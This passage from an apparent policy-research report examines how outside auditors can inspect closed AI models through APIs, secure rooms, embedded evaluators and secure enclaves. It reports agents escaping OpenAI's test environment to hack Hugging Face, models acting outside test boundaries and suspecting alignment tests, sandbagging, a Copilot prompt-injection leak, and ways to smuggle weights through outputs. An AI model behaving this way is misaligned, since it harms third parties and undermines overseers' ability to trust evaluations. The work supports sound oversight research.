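or about two years. At two bytes per weight, it takes about four. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model. The limit has to apply to all users together, because ten people who colluded and had 1 GB each would need only about 75 days.

The same limit does little to protect anything smaller. The table again assumes one byte per weight, two bytes for every other number, and four bytes per token of text.

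| What leaves the service | Size | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 744 GB | 744 days |
| Activations from one layer of width 8,192, for 3,000 transcripts of 300 tokens | 14.7 GB | 15 days |
| One million answers of 1,000 tokens | 4 GB | 4 days |
| All the logits for 4,096 prompts, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens | 0.8 GB | 20 hours |
| A probe's score for every token in the 3,000 transcripts | 1.8 MB | 3 minutes |
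| A prompt that defeats a safeguard | under 1 KB | under a second |
| The model's width | 2 bytes | under a second |

The logits in the fourth row are roughly enough to work out the width of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo. An outsider who did the calculation on the host's machine would need to take away only the width, which fits in two bytes. A competitor could collect a million of the model's responses in four days, which would be a sizeable training set for distillation.

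The limit on outgoing data also slows honest work more than distillation, since downloading activations for one ordinary probe takes almost four times as long as downloading a million answers. To protect its model's architecture, abilities and safeguards, a developer has to check what data leaves as well as how much.

### How strong the case for secrecy is

Developers may worry even about auditors they trust. A small evaluation group may well have weaker defences than the company whose model it studies, which makes it an easier target for someone trying to steal the model. An attacker who steals an evaluator's password can reach whatever the evaluator could. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety classifiers learn about its harmful abilities and ways around its defences. An evaluator who works for several companies may also carry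 know-how from one to another without meaning to.

Developers also can't be sure which values are safe to release. Carlini and colleagues discovered their attack in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. Someone may invent a method next year that extracts confidential information from an interface that seems harmless now, and an outsider who has saved activations could apply the new method to them. Small disclosures also add up, so a developer that judges each request separately may underestimate the total. White-box tools have a mixed record in audits, and a cautious developer could reasonably ask why it should accept a risk it can't measure for an uncertain benefit.

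Much of this risk depends on what leaves the developer's machines, and many inspections need very little to leave. A host can return a probe's scores or a map of patching effects, and one layer may be enough for some audits. However, an auditor who sees only scores can't notice an unexpected pattern in the activations. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use, such as accounts that expire automatically, non-disclosure agreements and rooms on the company's premises where outsiders can read documents. Brundage and colleagues describe "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but stay out of their organisation's competitive decisions.

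Outsiders would also be few compared with the employees who already have access. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 auditors get the same access as 1,000 employees. If everyone is equally likely to cause a leak, the auditors raise the expected number of leaks by 1%. If each auditor is ten times as likely as an employee to cause one, they raise it by 10%. A developer can usually watch its own staff more closely than its visitors, so the argument is most convincing when auditors work under the same controls as employees.

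Secrecy is also risky, because a developer that decides what counts as sensitive can withhold a finding that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders may be unable to tell. An unreported flaw also stays open to anyone else who finds it. The team that found the leak in the logits came mostly from Google DeepMind and universities, so most of them were outsiders to OpenAI. They told the companies and waited 90 days, and both companies had made the attack harder by the time the team published. Hurel and colleagues describe a similar discovery in 2025, when researchers at Aim Security Labs found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data. Hurel and colleagues recommend agreeing, before an evaluation begins, on how to disclose such flaws.

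An objection based on trade secrets deserves less weight than one based on security. If an audit leaks a model's width, the developer bears most of the loss, and a contract can provide for compensation. Leaking the weights, or a way around the safeguards against helping with weapons, may harm other people in ways that money can't undo. Commercial secrecy therefore justifies limiting what auditors take away, but it is a poor reason to refuse an audit of whether a model is dangerous. Security is a strong reason to refuse copies of the weights, which few inspection methods need. A developer that refuses activations or gradients on security grounds should be able to name the attack it fears and explain how those values would help an attacker. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting the public or its market position.

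## Inspection on the developer's own machines

Outsiders can inspect a closed model on the machines that already hold its weights. They can connect through an API, send code for the developer to run, visit a secure room or join the company as embedded evaluators.

### Four ways to run one experiment

Suppose an auditor wants to train a deception probe on one layer of a closed model and test it on 3,000 transcripts.

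With an API that returns selected internals, the auditor works from her own office, sending each transcript to the developer's server and naming the layer she wants to read. The server checks that her account may read that layer and runs the model. It then returns the activations, or trains the probe itself and returns only the scores. The auditor decides what to run, and both she and the developer can see the results, but she can't see which model produced them. Once the model is public, she can send the same prompts to the ordinary API and compare the replies, or the token probabilities if the API returns them. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change a good deal in the last weeks before release, so a mismatch wouldn't prove bad faith.

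If the developer won't open such an interface, the auditor can write a program and send it to the developer to run. She has to debug it on an open-weight model because she can't test it on the developer's model. The developer's staff read the code, run it, check the output for secrets and return what they are willing to release. They see the raw result first, and she may never see it. This arrangement also gives her the least evidence about which model ran. She could have the program record some ordinary replies and compare them with the public model's, but staff who have read the code would know which replies she planned to check.

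On a visit to a secure room, the auditor sits at one of the developer's machines and runs the probe herself. She sees every activation and can follow up an odd result the same afternoon, but she leaves with only the notes and figures that staff have cleared. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use for such visits, including escorts, background checks and a record of everything the visitor does on the computer. To check that she is inspecting the model customers use, she can ask staff to load the weights in front of her and calculate a checksum. She would then need to compare it with the checksum of the file that serves customers, which also comes from the developer.

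An embedded evaluator stays for weeks or months. She can run the probe on several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and ask the engineers why the scores jumped between two of them. She sees raw results much as employees do. She also has the best chance of confirming that she is inspecting the model customers use, because she could trace a checkpoint from the training run to the servers that customers use. Tracing it requires the company's logs and help from its engineers, and the agreement may not include either.

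None of these checks gives proof that is independent of the developer, which would take cryptography or special hardware.

### Three levels of access

An agreement to give outside researchers access must also specify what information about the model they may receive and how long their access lasts. Charnock and colleagues combine these terms with model access in three cumulative levels, AL1 to AL3, designed for testing dangerous abilities.

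| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | queries, training checkpoints, a version without safety training, raw chain of thought, the option to switch off filters | fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling method, token probabilities, the filters' responses | all activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss, direct access to the filters |
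| Training data | topics left out, topics that could aid misuse, subjects of fine-tuning and safety training | – | detailed contents and how staff selected them |
| Deployment | system prompt, tools and permissions | tool configurations and sampling settings | design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
| Developer's own tests | statements about the results | detailed methods | full reports and transcripts |
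| Safeguards | list, design and performance | – | filter thresholds, safety training data, rules for staff access |
| Time | at least 20 business days | at least 20 business days | more than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a large jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result. They think developers could offer AL2 now. They also match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though they admit the code is open to interpretation.

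The three aspects are best considered together, because an evaluator with one week can't make much use of full transcripts of the developer's own tests. Deeper access can partly make up for limited time, since token probabilities reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs. But Charnock and colleagues don't think one aspect can replace another. Even a complete description of the training data may not lead an evaluator to a backdoor.

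The levels are rather coarse for inspecting internals. Charnock and colleagues class reading some activations as grey-box access, but their list for AL2 doesn't include any activations. An auditor who wants one layer's activations for a linear probe would therefore have to ask for AL3, which also includes gradients and the safety training data. A developer might well refuse AL3 even if it would have agreed to share the one layer.

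### The proposal for equal access

Apollo Research and AVERI proposed a different standard in May 2026. If a developer's own staff relied on some form of access to test a model, outside evaluators should get access that works equally well, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. The standard therefore rises as developers adopt new testing methods.

Equal access alone would not let outsiders inspect a model's internals if the developer never examined them itself. The proposal therefore adds a minimum level of access: raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, relevant tools and intermediate activations. This is enough to use probes and to try to draw out hidden abilities. The minimum doesn't include gradients, so an evaluator might still be unable to run gradient-based attacks.

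Apollo Research and AVERI also ask for steerable endpoints, which are addresses on the developer's server where evaluators could send requests and switch on the developer's own steering. With Claude Mythos Preview, for example, an outsider could run her own tests with and without Anthropic's suppression of evaluation awareness and compare how often the model misbehaves. The developer wouldn't have to reveal the steering vector. For comparison, the evaluator should also ask for a random vector of the same size.

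Outside researchers can claim equal access only if they know what the insiders used. Developers disclose some of this in system cards, the reports they publish with new models, but they choose how much.

### What outsiders have received

Evaluators can now read the chain of thought fairly often. METR and Apollo have used reasoning traces in their tests of OpenAI's models since GPT-5 (August 2025), according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). In one test, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% when the incentive was absent. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have had no reason to doubt the good result.

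Some evaluators also get models with fewer safeguards. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, all through an API, as well as OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risks. OpenAI (2026) says that outside testers of hacking ability sometimes receive versions with lowered safeguards, and that two of these testers reported incidents in which a model acted outside the test's intended boundaries. These incidents are a reason to handle such versions carefully, but not a strong argument for testing them only at the developer's site, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's own test environment.

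Records of fine-tuning access are harder to find. Charnock and colleagues cite an example from OpenAI in 2023, but METR's list for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't include fine-tuning. This is a serious gap because fine-tuning was the most useful form of access in the sandbagging game.

Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that external evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models, and METR's list from June does not include activations. Some outsiders have studied a closed model's internals with the developer's staff, as in the activation oracles study that included Claude Haiku 3.5, but that is research collaboration rather than external evaluation. Developers may also have granted access that neither side has disclosed.

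Evaluators rarely get much time with a model. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but got four, and had to reduce the scope of its tests. Four days is a fifth of the minimum for AL1. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model comes out.

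### The Hugging Face investigation

The most detailed public account of an outside team's access is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes the terms on which the team investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI.

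On 29 July, the team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI had conducted its own inquiry.

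The team originally had two days at OpenAI's offices, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then invited the researchers back for two more two-day visits in August. On the last visit, it gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier ones. In total, they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Without the later visits, they would have seen less than a quarter of those transcripts. The extra time also let them correct mistakes. For example, they had thought a word that recurred in the agents' messages referred to the phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

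The team couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the agents' main message board. The check is useful because it compares two separate records, although OpenAI supplied both. Another 18.8 million entries from the same store weren't in their dataset, so they worked with an OpenAI researcher to confirm that these didn't look like deliberate messages.

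Goyal and colleagues could not query the main model, which ran about 95% of the agents. They mention this restriction but not OpenAI's explanation that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. If so, OpenAI wasn't treating outsiders worse than its staff. The restriction still weakened the evidence, because nobody could restart an agent just before it joined the attack, change its instructions and see whether it still took part. The team had unusually good access to the agents' written reasoning, but it lists no activations or weights among its data, so it had no access to the model's internals.

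OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is consistent with this account. It describes the main model as an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. METR and Redwood, which published a separate, independent report, weren't the only outsiders involved, since OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. The two reports can't fully confirm each other, because OpenAI's drew partly on METR and Redwood's work, and they neither saw OpenAI's report before publication nor were asked to check it.

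Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July, while Wijk and colleagues say it began on 26 June. The difference hardly matters, because nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic appointed the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Its staff are to have access comparable to an employee's, including observing training, talking to staff and examining how Anthropic builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In October, the details of Faculty's access were still under discussion, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. AI companies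 and evaluators were also discussing whether company employees should watch the embedded teams work. It is unclear from these articles whether Faculty can read activations, because observing training could mean looking inside the model or only following its test scores.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The table is based on the announcements quoted in thezvi's newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

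| Assessor | Subject | Access | Length | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some staff | four months | not mentioned |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | samples from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | not given | not mentioned |
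| Transluce | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some staff | six weeks | not mentioned |
| Goodfire | monitoring of training runs, debugging and alignment | models and internal systems, with Goodfire's own interpretability software | not given | yes |

The first three agreements may still allow some work on internals. A checkpoint contains the weights, so an evaluator who could run her own code on one could also read its activations. METR's agreement refers to sampling from checkpoints, which suggests that METR gets only the model's replies. Apollo is to receive tools and compute for independent testing, which could mean running its own code on the model or only getting replies.

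Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the only one whose agreement clearly covers internals. The agreement goes further than anything Charnock and colleagues had found in January. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work, which seems fair, even though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Helping a developer debug its model is useful, but it is a different job from telling the public whether the developer's safety claims are true.

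Several safety researchers think the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with others. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

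In October, METR had said it wanted a broader arrangement, in which evaluators would have access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI wrote the footnote itself.

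The agreements still improve on most earlier evaluations. Apollo's four months are far longer than the minimum for AL1, and Charnock and colleagues had found no company that gave evaluators more than 20 business days. Apollo will also see training data, which developers have seldom shown to outsiders. But its agreement doesn't mention the activations that AL3 requires, so its access doesn't fully match any one level.

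### What the outsider still depends on

None of these arrangements requires outsiders to own a large computer. During their six days, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. Few university groups could have paid for that much usage. But the pace of the investigation depended on OpenAI's willingness to raise the limit.

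OpenAI also supplied the main research tool. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers found that their research agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies but weren't confident that they would have caught them. Having an open-weight model review the transcripts as well, on OpenAI's machines so that the transcripts stayed there, would have reduced the dependence on OpenAI's model.

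The developer's tools can also improve a test. OpenAI asks evaluators who measure its models' abilities to run at least one baseline in Codex, its software for running models as agents. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the software condensed earlier material so that the model could keep track of it. Evaluators whose own software lacked this feature would have underestimated the model. They can reasonably use Codex, as long as they can also test the model without it.

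An outside auditor who inspects internals depends more on the developer's software, because mistakes are harder to notice. If a server returns activations from the wrong layer or token, a deception probe may find nothing, and the auditor may take this as evidence that the model is not deceptive. She can check for such faults by first training a probe for something obvious, such as whether the prompt is in English or French. If that probe fails, something is wrong with the set-up.

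This check wouldn't catch a developer that deliberately returned activations from a different model, since those would also distinguish English from French. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, probes had only limited success against a developer who reported real activations for the wrong input. An embedded evaluator has more ways to uncover such deception than someone with only API access, because she can compare what the server returns with logs and with what engineers tell her.

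Other researchers also can't repeat the work without the developer's help. Anyone who doubts a finding about an open-weight model can download the same weights, but the developer of a closed model would have to keep the exact version the first team tested and give a second team access to it. OpenAI had good reason to lock away the main model in the Hugging Face attack, but as long as it stays locked, nobody can test the investigators' conclusions on it.

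Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, who have deep access, with a much larger group of outside auditors, who are more independent but see less. A developer could combine the two by letting embedded evaluators choose some findings for outside teams to repeat through a restricted API. OpenAI's agreements, as announced, don't provide for this. Each of the four assessors also has its own subject, so none is assigned to check another's results.

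## Secure enclaves that keep weights hidden during inspection

An auditor who works on a developer's machines has to show the developer her method, and she can't independently prove which model she tested. A secure enclave could help with both problems. It encrypts its own memory so that the machine's operator can't read it, and its chip can sign a report on the software running inside. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, from the privacy software non-profit OpenMined, dates the first commercial versions to 2004. For years, enclaves could protect only small programs on ordinary processors. Large models need GPUs, and GPUs that support enclaves became available only recently.

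Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem that enclaves are meant to solve. Let P_M be the information the model's owner M wants to keep private and R_E the information the evaluator E requires. P_E and R_M are the same for the other party. The two have a mutual privacy problem if

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

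which means that each needs something the other wants to hide. In a test for deception, the evaluator needs activations that the developer treats as secret. The developer wants to see any code that will run next to its weights, while the evaluator wants to hide her tests so that nobody can train the model to pass them.

### The protocol in order

Suppose the auditor wants to run her deception probe on 3,000 transcripts without showing the developer the probe or the transcripts. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describe similar procedures with seven main steps.

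1. **Measure the software.** As the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of a file changes. In simplified form, the running total after layer i is r_i = H(r_(i−1) ‖ H(layer_i)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two codes. The final value depends on every layer, from the firmware that starts the machine to the program that runs the audit.

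2. **Sign the attestation.** The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. It signs a report that contains the measurements and a public key the enclave has just created for this session.

3. **Let both parties check it.** Each party sends a random number that the report must include, so the host can't reuse an old report. Each then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurements with the values it expects. A party can calculate those values by building the software from its published source code, provided that every build gives an identical file.

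4. **Load the weights and tests.** The developer encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts her transcripts and probe, with keys that only this enclave can recover.

5. **Run the agreed work.** The enclave runs only code that both parties have approved. If part of the code is secret, its owner can black it out, and the enclave confirms that the hidden part calls only functions on an agreed list. Adding two tables of numbers could be on the list, but opening a network connection could not.

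6. **Check the output.** The software compares the result with the agreed rules on what may leave. In Schnabl and colleagues' version, the enclave also signs a record that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.

7. **Shut down.** The chip destroys the temporary key that encrypted the memory, so nobody can read anything left there.

| Step | What it shows | What the parties still have to trust |
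|---|---|---|
| Measure | which software started | that this software has no serious flaws |
| Sign | that a genuine chip produced the report | the manufacturer's keys and closed firmware |
| Check | that the report is new and matches the expected software | whoever built the software for comparison |
| Load | that only this enclave can decrypt the material | that the developer supplied the model it really uses |
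| Run | that only approved code ran | the people who reviewed the code |
| Check output | which weights and tests produced the result | that the rules for output are strict enough |
| Shut down | that the memory key is gone | that nothing leaked earlier |

### The double-blind pilot

Google DeepMind and its partners used this kind of procedure on a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, August 2026). The model ran on one H100 in Google's cloud. OpenMined's PySyft software handled the uploads and approvals.

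AVERI tested the model with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Evaluators need to keep their test prompts secret because a model that has trained on them gets a misleadingly good score. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of this problem in about half of 31 models. With an ordinary API, evaluators have only the developer's promise not to store or use their prompts.

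The pilot hid the weights from the evaluators and, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, hid both prompts and responses from Google DeepMind. A diagram by Trask and colleagues shows only aggregate scores leaving the enclave, but their text says that AVERI staff decrypted and judged the model's outputs. In either case, the evaluators did not receive activations or gradients, so they had black-box access with better protection for the tests. The paper doesn't report Gemini's scores, so it provides evidence about the procedure but not about Gemini's safety.

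An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, ran GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. The model weights and the dataset were already public, so the trial had no secret weights or data to protect.

Trask and colleagues admit several gaps in the newer pilot. They could not rebuild Gemini's inference code using only open-source layers, so nobody could fully inspect it or fully check it against the list of permitted functions. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Outsiders also can't reproduce individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because Google's private signing keys are among the inputs. Google's own service both signed and verified the attestation report.

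These gaps matter more because Google owned the model, the cloud and the verification service, and AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from Google. Trask and colleagues argue that breaking the enclave's guarantees would require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude. That is less reassuring when the cloud company has an interest in the audit, as Google did. There is no sign that Google read the prompts, but AVERI depended on Google's honesty more than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" suggests. The same test in a rival's cloud, with an independent verifier, would give stronger assurance.

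### A glass-box design for model internals

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extends the idea to model internals. Its "glass-box" design combines an enclave with a standard interface for inspection and a controlled way to release results. The evaluator can see signals from inside the model but not the raw weights. Tlaie and Farrell had discussed how to secure such evaluations a year earlier. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank where both have worked, set out a similar architecture in a white paper.

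According to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), the white paper's interface lets an auditor capture activations, steer the model and compute gradients with respect to the input. In a mixture-of-experts model, she can also see which groups of weights handled each token. She could use this access to train probes, test steering vectors and search for prompts that make the model fail. The list doesn't include fine-tuning, the most useful form of access in the sandbagging game, so an auditor looking for hidden abilities would need to negotiate it separately.

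A standard interface needs less review than the free-form experiments that NNsight supports, because the parties can approve each operation once. But adding a new method would change the software and its measurement, so both parties would have to review and approve the software again.

### What may leave the enclave

Egress control has to deal with an auditor's code that hides secrets in permitted output. A malicious program could disguise part of a weight as a probe score. One simple way to limit this is to allow less information in each result:

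maximum leak in bits = number of values × log₂(number of possible values)

In the auditor's test, 3,000 transcripts of 300 tokens each give 900,000 scores, which at two bytes per score could carry up to 1.8 MB of hidden information. Rounding each score to two decimal places leaves 101 possible values and reduces the maximum to about 750 KB. Releasing only one rounded score per transcript reduces it to about 2.5 KB. The enclave could also release only the probe's overall AUROC, which takes a few bytes, but then the auditor could not tell which transcripts looked suspicious.

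Like a daily download limit, this cap has to apply to the whole audit, and it does little to protect small secrets. The parties could have someone read each result before its release, but a reader from the developer would learn the findings first. *Auditor in a box* suggests a possible alternative in which an open-source language model inside an enclave carries out commands that both parties have agreed on. Neither party would have to show its material to a person. But language models make mistakes, and text in the material could manipulate this one, so the parties would also need a firm limit on its output.

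### Why inspection is slower inside an enclave

In Pour Demain's technical brief, McCann-Sayles and Verma report a test of part of this design on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. The model ran on eight H200 GPUs with vllm-lens, an inspection tool from the UK AI Security Institute. They found that running it in an enclave, which the industry calls confidential computing, slowed inspection by 33.4% but ordinary text generation by only 6.7%. Both researchers work at Tinfoil, which sells the platform used in the test, so an independent repetition would be valuable. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the test measured speed with no secret weights to protect.

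The gap comes from how the processor (CPU) directs the GPUs. Generating one token takes hundreds of GPU operations. vLLM, the program that ran the model, normally records these once and then replays them with a single instruction per token. vllm-lens attaches hooks, small pieces of Python code that copy activations as each layer runs. The replay skips this code, so the tool turns replay off and the CPU has to send the operations one at a time.

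An enclave hardly slows the GPU's calculations, but it encrypts the traffic between CPU and GPU. A simplified formula for the time per token is

time = g + n × (c + e)

where g is the GPU's working time, n the number of exchanges with the CPU, c the usual cost of an exchange and e the extra cost of encryption. In an invented example, let g be 10 milliseconds, c 0.05 and e 0.02. With replay and 10 exchanges, the enclave raises the time from 10.5 to 10.7 milliseconds, or 2%. Without replay and with 600 exchanges, it raises the time from 40 to 52 milliseconds, or 30%.

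McCann-Sayles and Verma checked this explanation by turning off replay without using vllm-lens. The times in the table appear to come from a second, unnamed model.

| Set-up | Enclave off | Enclave on | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation with replay | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Replay off, no inspection | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not given |
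| Inspection with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Turning off replay caused most of the enclave's slowdown, and the hooks added little. Even without an enclave, turning off replay made the model run about 3.6 times slower, a larger slowdown that appears in the table but not in the percentages. Inspection inside an enclave took almost five times as long as ordinary generation outside one. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off replay only for the layers under inspection, which should reduce both slowdowns, but nobody had built this when they wrote.

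At Amazon's price of $47.76 an hour for a server of eight H200s, a 33.4% slowdown adds about $1,600 to an inspection that would otherwise take 100 hours. That is affordable for most audits. A probe on existing transcripts should have a smaller slowdown because it needs fewer exchanges per token.

These measurements cover only some of the proposed methods. The post *vLLM-Lens* introduces a tool that works only with the residual stream, the values passed from layer to layer. Computing gradients inside an enclave could have quite different overhead, since it takes a backward pass and more memory.

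On its page for a November 2026 event, OpenMined presented the results as the first public measurements of their kind and proposed a European pilot with a leading AI developer. Tlaie, who had done the research at Pour Demain, was by then working for OpenMined. OpenMined argued that the remaining obstacle was institutional rather than technical or economic. According to the ICML paper, however, the enclave hardware is ready for production but the inspection layer still has to be built and tested.

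### Attestable Audits and the cryptographic alternatives

Schnabl and colleagues measured a simpler system in 2025. They ran benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B inside an Amazon enclave that had no GPU, and rounded the weights to four bits to save memory. The enclave reduced speed by only about 10%, from 2.04 to 1.84 tokens per second on the same number of processor cores. But a GPU without an enclave produced 202 tokens per second, about 110 times as many as the enclave.

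In their introduction, they put the cost of enclave inference at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that is the ratio for the processor without an enclave. By their own figures, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, so the enclave costs about 48 times as much. They expect a version with suitable GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, and the later GLM-5.1 result suggests it could be lower still.

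A zero-knowledge proof can show that a developer ran a particular model without anyone trusting a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a code that fixes them without revealing them. For an input x and output y, it then produces a proof that

y = f(x, θ)

for the committed weights θ, where f is the model's computation. The auditor can check the proof without seeing θ. In the basic version, the developer runs the model and so sees x, which means that the proof protects the weights but not the auditor's prompts. It also can't show that customers receive answers from the same weights unless the developer supplies proofs for those answers too.

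Schnabl and colleagues describe proving a model's computation as orders of magnitude slower than their own method. Srinivasan, Youell and Zhang (2026) present DeepProve as the first system to efficiently verify a language model's whole computation. This is progress because a proof of only some layers would leave room for cheating in the others. Still, proofs are more practical for checking a few important answers than for running a large audit.

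Secure multi-party computation hides both parties' inputs by splitting every number into random-looking shares. The developer could split a weight of 5 into 12 and −7, keep one share and send the other to the auditor's computer. Addition is easy because each computer adds its own shares. To multiply a = a₁ + a₂ by b = b₁ + b₂, the computers need

ab = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂

The two middle terms combine shares from different computers, so the computers must exchange masked values. A language model multiplies numbers in every layer, which makes the connection between the computers a likely bottleneck. Basic versions also assume that both parties follow the procedure. Trask and colleagues use an enclave to get much the same privacy without exchanging masked values, but this requires trusting the hardware.

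| Method | What it can show or hide | What it relies on | Evidence on speed and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | hides weights and tests, and links a score to a model | Amazon's enclave | 8 billion weights at four bits, about 110 times slower than a GPU |
| Glass-box test | can hide weights and tests while returning selected internals | GPU and CPU makers | 744 billion weights, 33.4% slower than the same inspection without an enclave |
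| Zero-knowledge proof | shows that committed weights produced an output, and hides the weights | mathematics | DeepProve covers a whole language model, but the approach is orders of magnitude slower than Attestable Audits |
| Multi-party computation | hides both parties' inputs | the parties not sharing what they hold and, in basic versions, following the procedure | traffic between the computers at every layer |

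### Flaws in the chip and its firmware

Encryption hides the contents of memory, but the machine's operator may still see which parts of memory a program uses. In 2026, security researchers exploited this in Intel TDX, the technology that protected the CPU's memory in the Gemini pilot. A model's software splits a prompt into tokens by looking up pieces of text in a table, and the researchers inferred the prompt from the pattern of lookups. Their attack assumed a dishonest host, and the host in the pilot was Google.

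Better software can block some attacks of this type, for example by making the pattern of lookups the same for every prompt. Chip makers also issue security updates, and an auditor can reject an enclave whose attestation shows an old version. But this check doesn't protect against flaws that nobody has reported.

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but makes attacks harder and is useful as one layer of defence. This seems the right way to treat enclaves in an audit. An enclave adds protection to weights on an already guarded server, but moving the weights to a poorly guarded site and relying on an enclave to protect them could leave them less safe.

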